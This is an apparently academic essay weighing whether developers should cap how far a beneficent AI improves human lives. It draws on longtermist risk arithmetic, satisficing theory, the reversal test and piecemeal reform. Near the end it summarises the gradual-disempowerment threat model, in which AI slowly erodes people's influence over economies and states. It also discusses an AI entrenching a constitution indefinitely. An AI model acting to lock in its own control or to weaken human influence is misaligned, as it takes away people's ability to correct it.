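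On this view, a temporary cap on a beneficent AI therefore forgoes very little value. With *P* at 80%, a five-year cap is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one part in 250 million. In the previous section's scenario, where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a planner who counts only existing people launches after eight months. A planner who counts every possible life should keep waiting as long as another year of research lowers the risk by more than about one part in a billion, which in the same scenario means waiting about 160 years.

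That figure assumes nothing else can destroy humanity in the meantime. If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and a successful launch would end them, the best wait falls to about 29 years. People who care about future generations can accept a delay, but they still have to compare the risk of launching with the risk of waiting.

### When the cap is permanent

A cap that is never lifted, by contrast, could itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom defines existential risks to include anything that could "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. In 2013 he listed permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, as one kind of existential catastrophe alongside extinction. A cap that confined 10 billion people to the Solar System forever would be an example. By the lower of his two estimates,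 it would allow only one in ten trillion of the lives the supercluster could support, however pleasant those 10 billion people found it.

Not every permanent cap is that severe. A level cap that held each person's life at "good enough" but let people settle other stars would forgo some quality in each life without reducing the number of people who live. A mandate cap would prevent settlement of other stars only if nobody ever asked the AI for help in reaching them.

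Even a temporary cap could become permanent, and for future generations the length of the cap matters far less than that risk. Suppose a cap lowers the risk of extinction from 20% to 15%, but there is a probability *q* that nobody ever lifts it and humanity stagnates. If stagnation counts as a total loss, the cap is worthwhile only when 0.85 × (1 − *q*) is greater than 0.80, which means *q* must be below about 5.9%.

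### An acceptable outcome

Bostrom summarised his advice as a rule of thumb, *maxipok*: maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This looks odd given that he started with maximising, because the rule treats every OK outcome alike, much as a satisficer treats every good-enough option alike.

Suppose extinction is worth 0, a typical surviving civilisation 90 and the best possible one 100. If humanity has an 80% chance of survival, raising that to 85% adds 4.5 in expected value, while improving every surviving civilisation from 90 to 91 adds only 0.8. As long as survivors do nearly as well as they could, someone maximising expected value loses little by ignoring the differences between them and simply maximising the chance of an OK outcome. That rule still never allows anyone to settle for a 95% chance of an OK outcome if 96% is available.

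*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against the assumption that survivors will do nearly as well as they could. It describes a hypothetical world government that would lower the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, making the future 5% less valuable at every later date. The government would therefore reduce the expected value of the future from 99% of what it could be to 95%. Maxipok would still favor the government, because a 5% loss is too small to count as a catastrophe. It would also favor a permanent cap on AI with the same effects.

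Bostrom had earlier defended that assumption by suggesting that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best path open to them. If so, people would eventually notice that they were losing 5% to a cap and remove it. But future people would have to both discover what is best and want it. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of an immortal dictator who learns what is good and doesn't care, or who avoids moral arguments for fear of changing their mind. Groups with different values might also divide the stars among themselves, and the future could then be anywhere between worthless and ideal, depending on their shares. These objections seem strong enough to limit maxipok to choices where the risk of catastrophe far outweighs everything else.

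### Delay and permanent loss

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord offers a way to compare such losses by drawing humanity's future as a curve showing the value produced each year over time. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Bringing progress forward shifts the curve left, delaying it shifts the curve right, and a lasting change in how good life is shifts it up or down.

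If humanity's end date is fixed, say by the death of the last stars, a delay costs roughly

(value of a year at the end − value of a year now) × length of the delay

because people spend a few more years at today's level and a few fewer at the final one. The length of the future doesn't appear in the formula. A permanent loss, by contrast, costs the yearly loss multiplied by all the years that remain.

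If humanity has a million years left, and the value of each year soon rises from 1 unit to 100 and stays there, the whole future is worth about 100 million units.

| Change | Cost (units) |
|---|---|
| Five-year delay, fixed end date | 495 |
| Permanent cap at 99 units a year | 1 million |
| Permanent cap at 50 units a year | 50 million |
| New 1% risk of extinction soon | 1 million |

A permanent cap that takes away 1% of the good is about 2,000 times as bad as a five-year delay, and as bad as a 1% risk of extinction.

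A delay might even help. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord considers a technology so destructive that humanity dies out soon after discovering it. Faster progress would then bring extinction sooner, and a five-year delay would give people five more years at today's level, a gain of 5 units.

A rate cap that nobody ever lifts is harder to classify, because the delay keeps growing. If every stage of progress takes 1% longer, humanity is one year behind after a century and 10,000 years behind after a million years. If value levels off within a few thousand years, the total loss is only a few dozen years at the higher level. If value instead rises steadily until the end, humanity loses 1% of all future value.

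Ord warns that many apparently permanent improvements would have happened later anyway. For example, people invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so no one group of early farmers changed the long-run future much by being first. By the same reasoning, one company's cap on its own AI probably only delays any good that a rival would later do anyway. A cap that binds every developer is much more likely to cause a lasting loss.

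### Whether possible people count

This argument gives weight to people who may never exist, which many person-affecting views reject. Bostrom notes that almost any large decision changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, so a cap would lead to different people being alive in the year 3000. None of them could say that the cap had made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Someone who holds a person-affecting view can therefore oppose a cap on behalf of people now alive, but has little basis for opposing it on behalf of distant generations.

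Giving possible people some weight, but much less than existing people, hardly changes Bostrom's conclusion. Over a billion years, 10²³ people at a time comes to about 10³⁰ lives. If each counts for a billionth of an existing person, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is still worth 10¹⁹ existing lives. A five-year delay in curing most diseases would result in about 300 million deaths. The delay would outweigh the reduction in risk only if the weight were below about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, which is zero in practice.

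Defenders of person-affecting views can reply that they do mean zero. But few philosophers are certain of any theory of population ethics, and even slight doubt seems to make the enormous numbers matter again.

### Whether the danger ever passes

The billion-year horizon also depends on humanity continuing to survive after the present dangers pass. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers what happens if new dangers keep arising. In his simplest model, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four times as much as a single century. If the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999 times as much.

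In this model, removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century, whatever the level of risk, because the same danger returns in the next century. If the risk is 20% a century, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth five years of human existence, compared with Bostrom's figure of 10 million years.

Thorstad finds that the larger values return if humanity is in a short "time of perils", after which the risk falls to a very low level. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

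| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares this to the situation of someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

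Thorstad doubts that the danger will soon pass, because technology created much of the present risk and future technology will be more powerful. A commenter on the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* replied that people will spend more on not dying as they become richer, which should drive the risk down. Thorstad discusses an economic model with the same logic and objects that safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. He adds that each country has an incentive to leave the expense of reducing risk to others.

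Even slight confidence in a safer future restores much of the value of reducing risk. Someone who gives the most favourable case in the table a 10% probability, and counts nothing for the rest, should still value the cut in risk at 16 centuries. Nor does the risk have to be very low. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* calculates that with a 0.001% chance of extinction every thousand years, humanity has only about a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years, but its expected survival time is still about 100 million years.

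Thorstad also questions how many people would be alive in each century, since birth rates fall below replacement as countries get richer. In a forum reply to *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt argued that low fertility is unlikely to last, because groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population. Some people also want to create vast numbers of digital minds, and Greenblatt sees no clear opposition to them.

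Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the danger, which is the possibility that matters most for a cap on a beneficent AI. If an uncapped AI could lower the risk from 20% a century to 0.1%, humanity's expected future would grow from four centuries to 999, and humanity would lose 995 expected centuries if a cap prevented this. Developers could avoid most of the loss by exempting protection against extinction from the cap, provided the AI could supply that protection without the powers that made them want a cap.

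### Whether anyone can predict effects so distant

A cap may also matter less in the long run than expected, because later events undo its effects. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models this by assuming that each year there is some chance of an event that cancels the difference an earlier action made. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the difference lasts 1,000 years on average. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth about ten years of humanity's existence. Tarsney finds that the case for focusing on the far future holds up well for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

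The same uncertainty weakens the case against a permanent cap. If a revolution or a change of values is likely to end the cap within 1,000 years, future generations lose 1,000 years of progress, which is trivial over a billion years.

*Beyond Existential Risk* replies that advanced AI could make institutions last far longer than they ever have. An AI that enforced a constitution could store copies of itself in many places and check them against the original to keep its goals from drifting. If star systems are also easy to defend, whoever first settles them might keep them indefinitely. These possibilities give much more reason to worry about a cap written into such a constitution than about one set by a company policy that later managers can rewrite.

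Distant effects are sometimes fairly predictable. In the discussion Mathers started, the economist Philip Trammell pointed to asteroid monitoring, which is almost certain to help if it changes anything. Other participants answered that people who want to protect the far future mostly work on AI, where they disagree even about which projects raise the risk and which lower it. A cap on AI is more like those projects than like asteroid monitoring. Hardly anyone doubts that extinction would be permanent, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a particular cap makes it less likely.

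### Tiny probabilities and limits to value

Very large numbers can also lead to conclusions that almost nobody accepts. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people living in freedom and at peace. Suppose an AI could either guarantee this utopia forever or take a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of filling the supercluster with 10²³ equally happy people. Most of us would take the guarantee, even though the gamble offers a billion times as many people in expectation.

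In philosophy, *fanaticism* is the willingness to give up a guaranteed good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. William MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026) uses a series of trades to show why it is surprisingly hard to avoid. A 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare seems better than the original amount for certain. The next trade again multiplies the welfare by ten and the probability by 0.999, and it seems just as good. After 50,000 such trades, there is almost no chance of getting anything.

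Decisions about caps don't always involve such tiny probabilities. A donor might lower the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion, but a government that caps a dangerous AI might lower it by a percentage point, and societies regularly act on risks of that size. The problem is more serious for critics of permanent caps, because so many possible lives are at stake that they could end up accepting almost any risk to avoid such a cap.

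MacAskill's solution is that good lives add less value when many very similar ones already exist. He pictures every possible kind of experience as a point on a colour wheel. Each good experience lights up its own point and the area nearby, but the brighter an area already is, the less another experience there adds. In a simple version with nine cells, a cell that receives *x* units of welfare contributes *x*/(*x* + 1) to the value of the world, so 1 unit gives 0.5 and 3 units give 0.75. A world of identical lives can light at most six cells, so its value stays below 6 however many people it contains, while the value of a varied world can approach 9.

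MacAskill regards as the strongest objection to this view that suffering saturates too, so adding more suffering of the same kind to a world that already contains an enormous amount makes it only slightly worse. The view also implies that the value of creating new people can depend on whether similar people lived long ago or live in distant galaxies. He softens both problems by supposing that value grows almost in proportion to welfare until the number of near-copies becomes astronomical.

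If he is right, a cap that stopped an AI from copying the happiest possible mind across the galaxy would prevent very little good. Confining humanity to one planet could still prevent a great deal, since he suspects that coming close to the maximum value would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. But his view limits the risk worth taking to escape such a cap. If life under it has a tenth of the maximum value, a gamble between something better and extinction is worthwhile only if it has more than a 10% chance of success. If life under it has a millionth of the maximum value, a chance only slightly better than one in a million could be enough.

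## The case for stopping at good enough

Some philosophers think nobody is obliged to improve lives that are already good enough. Critics of caps generally assume the opposite, that an AI ought to improve people's lives whenever it can do so safely. If the philosophers are right, developers might be able to justify a level cap even in the hardest case, when further improvement is safe and requires no sacrifice from the benefactor.

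### When searching costs more than it finds

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they can't examine every option. Someone selling a house, for example, can't know what every future buyer would pay, so they set an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. They raise that price if good offers come easily and lower it if none come.

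Suppose the health ministry's AI examines possible plans one at a time. Each plan is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, and examining it uses up resources worth 2 points. If the best plan so far scores *x*, examining one more will improve on it by an average of

(100 − *x*)² / 200

At a score of 80 this comes to exactly 2 points, so the AI should accept the first plan that scores 80 or more, which it will find after five tries on average. If examining a plan costs only 0.02 points, it should hold out for 98. If examining plans is free, nothing short of 100 is good enough. (Simon doubted that people could usually work out the best stopping point, which is partly why he proposed a rougher rule.)

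Simon's reason for satisficing therefore weakens as searching takes less effort, so it applies less to an AI that can compare thousands of plans a minute than to someone selling a house. It is also only a reason to stop searching. If the AI has already found a plan that scores 95, the effort of searching is no reason to carry out one that scores 80.

### Moderate benevolence

In *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984), the philosopher Michael Slote argued that people can reasonably settle for less than the best even when something better is easily available. Someone who has had a good lunch might turn down a free chocolate bar they would enjoy because they are fine as they are. Slote thought the same was true of helping others. In one example, a hotel manager finds a poor family whose car has broken down outside. She gives them a free cabin, choosing the first on her list that is large enough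 and in good repair, and doesn't check whether a better one is empty. Slote thought she had been benevolent enough.

Philip Pettit replied in the same year that satisficing makes sense as a strategy for people who are short of time or information, but not for someone who can already compare both options. Suppose the manager has the keys to two empty cabins and knows which is nicer. Every reason to give the family a cabin is a stronger reason to give them the nicer one, so she has no reason to choose the other instead.

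Slote's defenders could answer that the family still has no right to complain, and that seems fair. But a permission to stop is much weaker than a level cap. The manager does nothing wrong whether she gives the family an adequate cabin or the best one, but a level cap would forbid the best one. To justify the cap, its defenders need a reason against doing more, and Slote offers only a reason why people don't have to do more.

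### Two meanings of enough

In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka (2014) distinguishes two versions of Slote's idea. On the absolute version, an outcome is good enough if it is above a fixed level. On the comparative version, it is good enough if it is reasonably close to the best the person could have achieved. Suppose the fixed level is a well-being score of 70, and "reasonably close" means achieving at least 80% of the largest possible improvement.

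| Starting score | Best achievable score | Improvement required by the absolute version | Improvement required by the comparative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 32 |
| 80 | 100 | 0 | 16 |

Hurka rejects the comparative version because it would permit a doctor to relieve only most of a patient's agony, even if the doctor could relieve all of it without sacrificing anything. He finds the absolute version attractive, but only for goods such as pleasure and contentment. He thinks we ought to help people who are miserable but have no duty to make reasonably happy people ecstatic.

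Knowledge and achievement seem different to Hurka. Bach or Einstein could have passed any ordinary threshold of achievement with little effort, and it would be odd to conclude that they had no duty to develop their talents further. Hurka also points out that the US armed forces' recruiting slogan urged people to be all they could be, not just some fraction of it.

So a cap that stops an AI from making contented people more contented fits Hurka's view fairly well, but one that stops it from teaching people or advancing science fits badly. Hurka is discussing people's duty to develop their own talents, though, so a critic of the cap would still have to show that others have a duty to help them. Under his principle, benefactors should also bring everyone up to the line. Healthy life expectancy is an average, so an AI that stopped once a country's figure reached 80 would not help the people there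 who still die at 40.

### Preventing good for no reason

Many philosophers regard the objection Ben Bradley raised in 2006 as the most serious one to satisficing. A rule that permits any good enough outcome also permits people to prevent better outcomes for no reason.

Suppose a charity is about to open a clinic in a district with a well-being score of 60. If the ministry's AI does nothing, the clinic will raise the score to 90. If the AI diverts some of the clinic's supplies, the score will reach only 70. If 70 is good enough, the rule permits the diversion, although it loses 20 points of well-being and benefits nobody. A cap that required the AI to keep the score at 70 would be even worse, because the AI would have to divert the supplies.

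Developers can avoid this by applying the cap only to the AI's own help. The AI then could not push the score above 70 itself, but it also could not interfere with the charity. This repair is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the AI should hold back its own help when giving it has no downside.

In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell proposes a more thorough fix. He thinks people may do less than the best only when doing the best would be too burdensome. His rule permits an action if it does at least as much good as every alternative that is either acceptably burdensome or no more burdensome than the action itself. Suppose a human official faces the choice about the clinic, with two more options, and morality can require up to 5 units of effort.

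| Option | District's score | Effort for the official |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the clinic's supplies | 70 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 90 | 0 |
| Help the clinic | 95 | 5 |
| Redesign the district's health service | 99 | 20 |

A simple threshold of 70 permits all four. Chappell's rule forbids the first two, because helping the clinic would do more good and take an acceptable amount of effort. The official may stop there or go beyond duty and redesign the health service.

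### Whether a machine can plead effort

Chappell uses "effort" to mean willpower, not money or physical exertion. He imagines someone who could save many lives by donating a large part of their savings, but has never considered it. He then imagines that this person sets up the donation while sleepwalking, gets used to the idea in a dream, and wakes up to find that they only have to let it go through. The donation costs the same in both cases, but letting it go through is easier and so, in his view, less demanding. Exercise is similar, in that people find it hard to start even when they know it will make them feel better straight away.

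On Chappell's view, morality can ask each person for as much effort as they must be willing to make to show adequate concern for others. A selfish person has to try harder than a kind one to meet that standard, so selfishness is no excuse for doing less.

If we replace the official with a machine that finds every option equally easy, all the numbers in the effort column become zero. Chappell's rule then permits only the option with the highest score. He accepts this kind of result for people. In one example, a pill temporarily removes Adam's emotions while he decides whether to save his best friend or five strangers. Chappell says that if saving the strangers is best and takes no great effort, Adam has to do it, because in his "coldly robotic state" he can't plead human weakness.

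An AI without tiredness or divided loyalties would always be in Adam's position. The computing power and electricity it uses are costs to other people, so they belong in the calculation of how much good each option does, but they don't strain the AI's will. The objection Chappell considers most serious is also weaker for an AI. His rule might leave people no room to train for a marathon or learn an instrument when they could use the same willpower to help others, but an AI built to help people may have no such projects to give up.

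Perhaps an AI can't deserve blame, in which case the excuse has to apply to its developers. They can reasonably say that building a more helpful AI would take years of hard work. Their excuse is weaker if they already have such an AI and cap how much it helps, which is more like cancelling the sleepwalker's donation.

*When Enough Is Not Enough* proposes replacing both Slote's threshold of good and Chappell's threshold of burden with a ratio between the two, so that people should do enough good for the burden they bear. On its own, this rule gives very little guidance to a helper that bears no burden. As the burden approaches zero, the ratio passes any threshold, however little good the helper does. A machine could then satisfy the rule by doing almost nothing, which is hard to accept when doing more would be just as easy.

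### If more would be bad, would less be good?

Defenders of a level cap could instead argue that further improvement would make things worse. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) suggests a way to check such claims. If someone thinks increasing something would be bad, we can ask whether reducing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they are saying that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few levels have that property, so they should explain why this one does. If they don't, we should suspect that they prefer the present level merely because they are used to it.

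People do seem to have this bias. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep what they had and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep their unreliable service and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

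Longer life is one of Bostrom and Ord's test cases. The US President's Council on Bioethics had worried that life might lose some of its worth if its end were too far off. The council also said that it would not want to shorten the present lifespan and did not consider it ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both a longer and a shorter maximum lifespan would be worse, it should explain why. Anyone who wants an AI to stop once healthy life expectancy reaches 80 should likewise explain why, if they think both 75 and 85 would be worse.

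They discuss four possible answers:

- Evolution may already have found the best level. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body, but evolution favours reproduction over happiness, and our surroundings have changed a great deal since the Stone Age.
- Changing level may cost more than it is worth. If everyone became four inches taller, we would have to replace clothes and buildings and get nothing obvious in return. Longer lives would disrupt pensions and careers, but most of that cost comes once and the benefit is permanent.
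- A change may be too risky, although this depends on how the possible losses compare with the possible gains. (It is also unavailable when the improvement is safe.)
- On a person-affecting view, there may be no reason to create people with better lives. But existing people can benefit from improvements too, provided the changes don't turn them into somebody else. Even large changes may be acceptable, since we don't think it is bad for children to grow up.

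Bostrom and Ord have a second test that deals with several of these answers at once. Suppose pollution is about to reduce healthy life expectancy from 80 to 75, and the AI has a permanent treatment that will add five years. Almost everyone would want people to have it. Years later the pollution clears, and life expectancy starts to rise towards 85. Nobody would say the ministry should pollute the air again to keep it at 80. But if 85 is acceptable then, it is hard to see why reaching 85 would have been bad before. A level cap that required the AI to hold life expectancy at 80 would fail in the same way as the rule that let it sabotage the clinic.

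The two situations do differ in one way that matters, since by the time the pollution clears, the ministry has years of evidence about the treatment that it lacked at the start. That difference supports testing the treatment before giving it to everyone, but it doesn't support a ceiling of 80.

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the reversal test is weaker against very large changes, because the best level is more likely to lie within a wide range than within a narrow one. Someone could consistently want people to live to 120 but not to 1,400. The test also doesn't apply to Slote or Hurka, who claim only that nobody has to provide more, not that more would be worse. Their claim gives developers no reason to forbid an AI to provide more.

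### Benefits nobody asked for

Some reasons for holding back don't depend on how well off people already are. Seana Shiffrin gave one of the best known in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). In her example, a rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortably off. He can't visit or communicate with them, so he flies over and drops a hundred gold cubes, each worth $5 million. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and admits that he is better off overall, but he isn't sure he would have agreed to the risk if asked.

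Shiffrin argues that the rich man wronged the man he injured and owes him an apology and compensation, even though the benefit was larger than the harm. She thinks a rescuer may break an unconscious person's arm while pulling them out of danger, because this prevents a greater harm, but that nobody may break it to give them a better memory or a higher IQ. She calls gains that neither remove nor prevent a harm "pure benefits", and thinks they don't justify injuring people who haven't agreed.

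If she is right, adding up life-years leaves out an important difference between preventing harm and providing pure benefits. An AI might be entitled to impose a small risk on people to stop an epidemic when it has no time to ask them, but not to make healthy people cleverer. This partly supports a level cap, because as people become healthier and safer, they have fewer harms left to remove, and more of what an AI could do for them is pure benefit. But the boundary is hard to draw. Extending a healthy life from 80 to 150 years might count as either preventing the harm of death or adding a pure benefit.

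Her principle may also be too strong. Shiffrin applies it to having children and concludes that procreation is more morally troubling than most people suppose, because parents expose a child to the harms of life without its consent. Cities also build concert halls and parks, although construction sometimes injures passers-by who never agreed to it. People may accept this because they can vote on the projects and claim compensation, whereas the islanders could do neither.

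A beneficent AI can also usually ask people before helping them, whereas the islanders had no way to answer. Shiffrin's argument therefore supports a mandate cap more than a level cap. It gives the AI no reason to refuse someone who understands the risk of a memory treatment and wants it anyway, provided the risk falls only on that person. The argument doesn't apply to a treatment that harms no one.

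Worries about control are similar. Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he values openness to what we can't choose. Bostrom and Ord note that he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now. His view may therefore pass the reversal test. Someone who thinks AI already has too much influence over people's lives could pass it too, but would have reason to restrain an AI whether it helps the badly off or the comfortable.

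The value of achievement is another reason for restraint. If an AI wrote all of a composer's music, the world might have better music, but the composer would have achieved nothing. This is a reason to teach people instead of doing everything for them, whether they are struggling beginners or as skilled as Bach.

### What can support a level cap

Risk can justify stopping at a certain level, because the gains still available may shrink as lives improve while the possible loss stays large. Suppose an AI can either stop or try a plan that would lose 1 million life-years if it failed. When health is poor and success would add 100 thousand life-years, the break-even risk of failure is 100 / 1,100, or 9.1%. When people are already healthy and success would add only 5 thousand, the break-even risk is 5 / 1,005, or 0.5%. At a 1% risk of failure, the AI should carry on in the first case and stop in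 the second. The stopping level depends on the risk, so if testing reduced the risk to 0.1%, the AI should carry on in the second case too.

Much the same reasoning applies to limited resources. If the last small improvements in one district use staff and equipment that would do more good elsewhere, the AI should move on, but it should come back if those improvements later require little of either.

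Consent could support a more lasting limit, since people may decide that they have had enough. But one person's refusal is no reason to withhold a safe treatment from a neighbour who wants it. If a country voted to cap everyone at the same level, the minority could fairly ask why the majority hadn't just declined the treatment for themselves. If more help is safe, free and welcome, people's already having enough may excuse a benefactor who stops, but it doesn't justify forbidding an AI to continue.

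## The case for small, reversible improvements

Nobody can be sure that a large improvement is as safe as it looks, and this is a stronger argument for caps than the claim that lives are already good enough. An AI and the people who instruct it will make mistakes, so they should prefer improvements that let them notice and correct those mistakes.

The philosopher Karl Popper made this argument about governments in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). His "utopian" engineer draws up a blueprint of the ideal society and rebuilds everything to match it. His "piecemeal" engineer looks for the most urgent evils and changes institutions such as health insurance or the courts one at a time.

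### Tracing a mistake to its cause

Suppose the ministry's AI changes hospital funding, doctors' pay and drug prices in the same year, and deaths then rise. The cause could be any one of the changes, any two together, or all three, which makes seven possible explanations. With ten changes, there would be 1,023. If the AI had changed only one thing, officials would still have to rule out coincidence, but they would have only one change to investigate.

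Popper gave further reasons in a 1940 lecture. *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) reprints it for programmers tempted to rewrite their software from scratch. Popper argued that even a benevolent dictator has trouble finding out whether a policy works, because dictatorship discourages people from complaining. Rebuilding a whole society inconveniences so many people for so long that the planner has to ignore most complaints, including the reasonable ones. After years of sacrifice, powerful people also have too much invested in the blueprint to admit that it was wrong.

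An AI need not be proud or afraid of losing office, but it would still learn about many mistakes only if people were willing to complain. The company that built it would also have a stake in the plan.

Popper accepted that engineers sometimes design a whole factory at once. They can do this, he said, because they have already made their mistakes on earlier machines and smaller models. By that reasoning, an AI could take larger steps as evidence builds up, as long as those steps resemble ones people have already tested.

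Popper also said that planners have too little experience of rebuilding a society to know enough to do it. Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, points out that people could get that experience by trying, but concedes that the Soviet Union tried, with poor results. If the plan called for 1,000 coffins in an area and only 800 people died, workers had to make the other 200 anyway. Planners judged factories partly by how much raw material they used, so factories made chandeliers heavy enough to risk falling. A modern AI could cancel the spare coffins as soon as the death figures came in. The chandeliers are a harder problem, because faster calculation doesn't help a planner who is measuring the wrong thing.

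The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended small steps for a different reason in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959). The University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* describes the two methods he compared. Under the "root" method, officials settle their values first and then look for the policy that best serves those values. Under the "branch" method, they work out their values while choosing between particular policies. Few people could say in the abstract how many months of life they would give up for a year without pain, but many could choose between a hospice and a cancer ward. Better forecasts would weaken Popper's argument more than Lindblom's, since even an AI that predicted every consequence would have to find out which consequences people prefer.

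It can be hard to tell which kind of engineering a government is doing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper himself at first regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal.

### A little better each year

Kevin Kelly's protopia is a more cheerful version of the same idea. In *Protopia*, a 2011 post on his blog The Technium, he rejected both utopia and dystopia in favour of a society that is better today than yesterday, "although it might be only a little better". In *The Inevitable* (2016), he describes protopia as a process of becoming, with no final state. In a later essay, he suggests an improvement of 1 or 2% a year, which people hardly notice at the time but which compounds. He expects every solution to create new problems, as ships led to shipwrecks, but thinks people still gain because each round leaves them with a few more choices.

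At 1% a year, life is 2.7 times better after a century, by whatever measure people have chosen. At 2% it is 7.2 times better. If developers turned protopia into a rule for an AI, it would be a rate cap or a step cap, not a level cap. Even at 1% a year, life would be about 21,000 times better after a thousand years. Kelly doesn't propose forbidding anything faster, though. He is describing how he thinks civilisation has improved and what people should aim for. (William MacAskill criticises protopia for giving too little guidance about where the steps should lead.)

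Not every measure can compound like this. Income can grow 7.2-fold, but a life rating of 5 out of 10 can at most double. Kelly also says that progress requires creating only 1% more than we destroy each year, which is a much weaker condition than a 1% improvement. If people destroy a tenth of what they have each year and create 1% more than that, they are only 0.1% better off, and after a century life is 1.1 times as good instead of 2.7 times.

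The slower path loses a great deal in the meantime. At 1% a year, it takes 199 years to reach the level that 2% reaches in 100. Over the first century, each place in the population receives the equivalent of about 172 years of life at today's level on the slower path and 318 on the faster one, a difference of 146 years.

Kelly adds that protopia works only if nothing interrupts the compounding, which supports the case for going slowly. Suppose improving by 2% a year carries some yearly risk of losing everything, while improving by 1% a year is safe. If that risk is 0.98% a year, both paths have the same expected level after a century, but the faster one has a 63% chance of losing everything by then. Most people would want the risk to be far lower before choosing the faster path.

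### What makes a change reversible

Small changes are easier to reverse than large ones, but being small doesn't guarantee that a change can be reversed. Suppose the ministry lets its AI read chest X-rays in one district, and the AI misses tumours. The ministry can reverse the change only if it finds out in time and there are still practising radiologists to take over. Somebody must also have the authority to switch back and be willing to use it. And the district must not have come to depend on the AI, for instance by taking on so many patients that radiologists could no longer read all the scans.

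OpenAI could withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model within days in 2025 because users quickly noticed the problem and the company still had the previous version. Missed tumours might take five years to show up in the death figures. If the AI made another change every year, the ministry would by then have several policies that relied on the first.

All four conditions have to hold at once. If each has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the ministry can reverse a mistake only about 66% of the time. Even a 66% chance of undoing a failure of the ministry's original ambitious plan before it does any damage would reduce the expected loss from a failure from 1 million life-years to 344 thousand, and raise the break-even risk from 8.2% to 90 / 444, or about 20%. A 90% chance would raise it to 45%.

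A ministry can make more ambitious changes if it invests in ways of reversing them. For example, it might pay some radiologists to keep reading scans that an AI has already read. This may look wasteful, but it would let the ministry go back to human readers if the AI failed.

### When small changes add up

A series of small changes can be irreversible even if people could have reversed each one. Suppose the ministry hands its AI 5% of the remaining medical decisions every year. It can go back to human doctors only while doctors still make at least half of all decisions, because below that level there would be too few of them to train the others it would need. The fourteenth transfer takes the doctors below half. It involves only about half as many decisions as the first, so a step cap applied to each transfer separately would allow it.

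In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that something similar could happen to society as a whole. They say economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and staff the army. Labour has received about 60% of US economic output for more than a century. If AI takes over the work, this reason for looking after people disappears, even if no AI ever tries to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less attentive to their citizens.

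Each of the four conditions for reversibility could fail along the way:

- Economic growth and better public services could hide people's loss of influence.
- Workers and firms would stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, perhaps years before it does.
- Companies that profit from AI would use their wealth to influence the governments that might restrain them, and firms that held out would lose business to those that didn't.
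- People without wages would depend on payments from the state, which would then have more power over them.

Trying to fix one of these problems can make another worse. Redistributing AI profits would keep people out of poverty but make them more dependent on whoever controls the payments. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Their scenario may be wrong to assume uninterrupted progress in AI, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes in such accounts. If progress stalled, or a conspicuous failure turned voters against AI, people might have time to recover some of their influence, but a ministry would be unwise to count on that.

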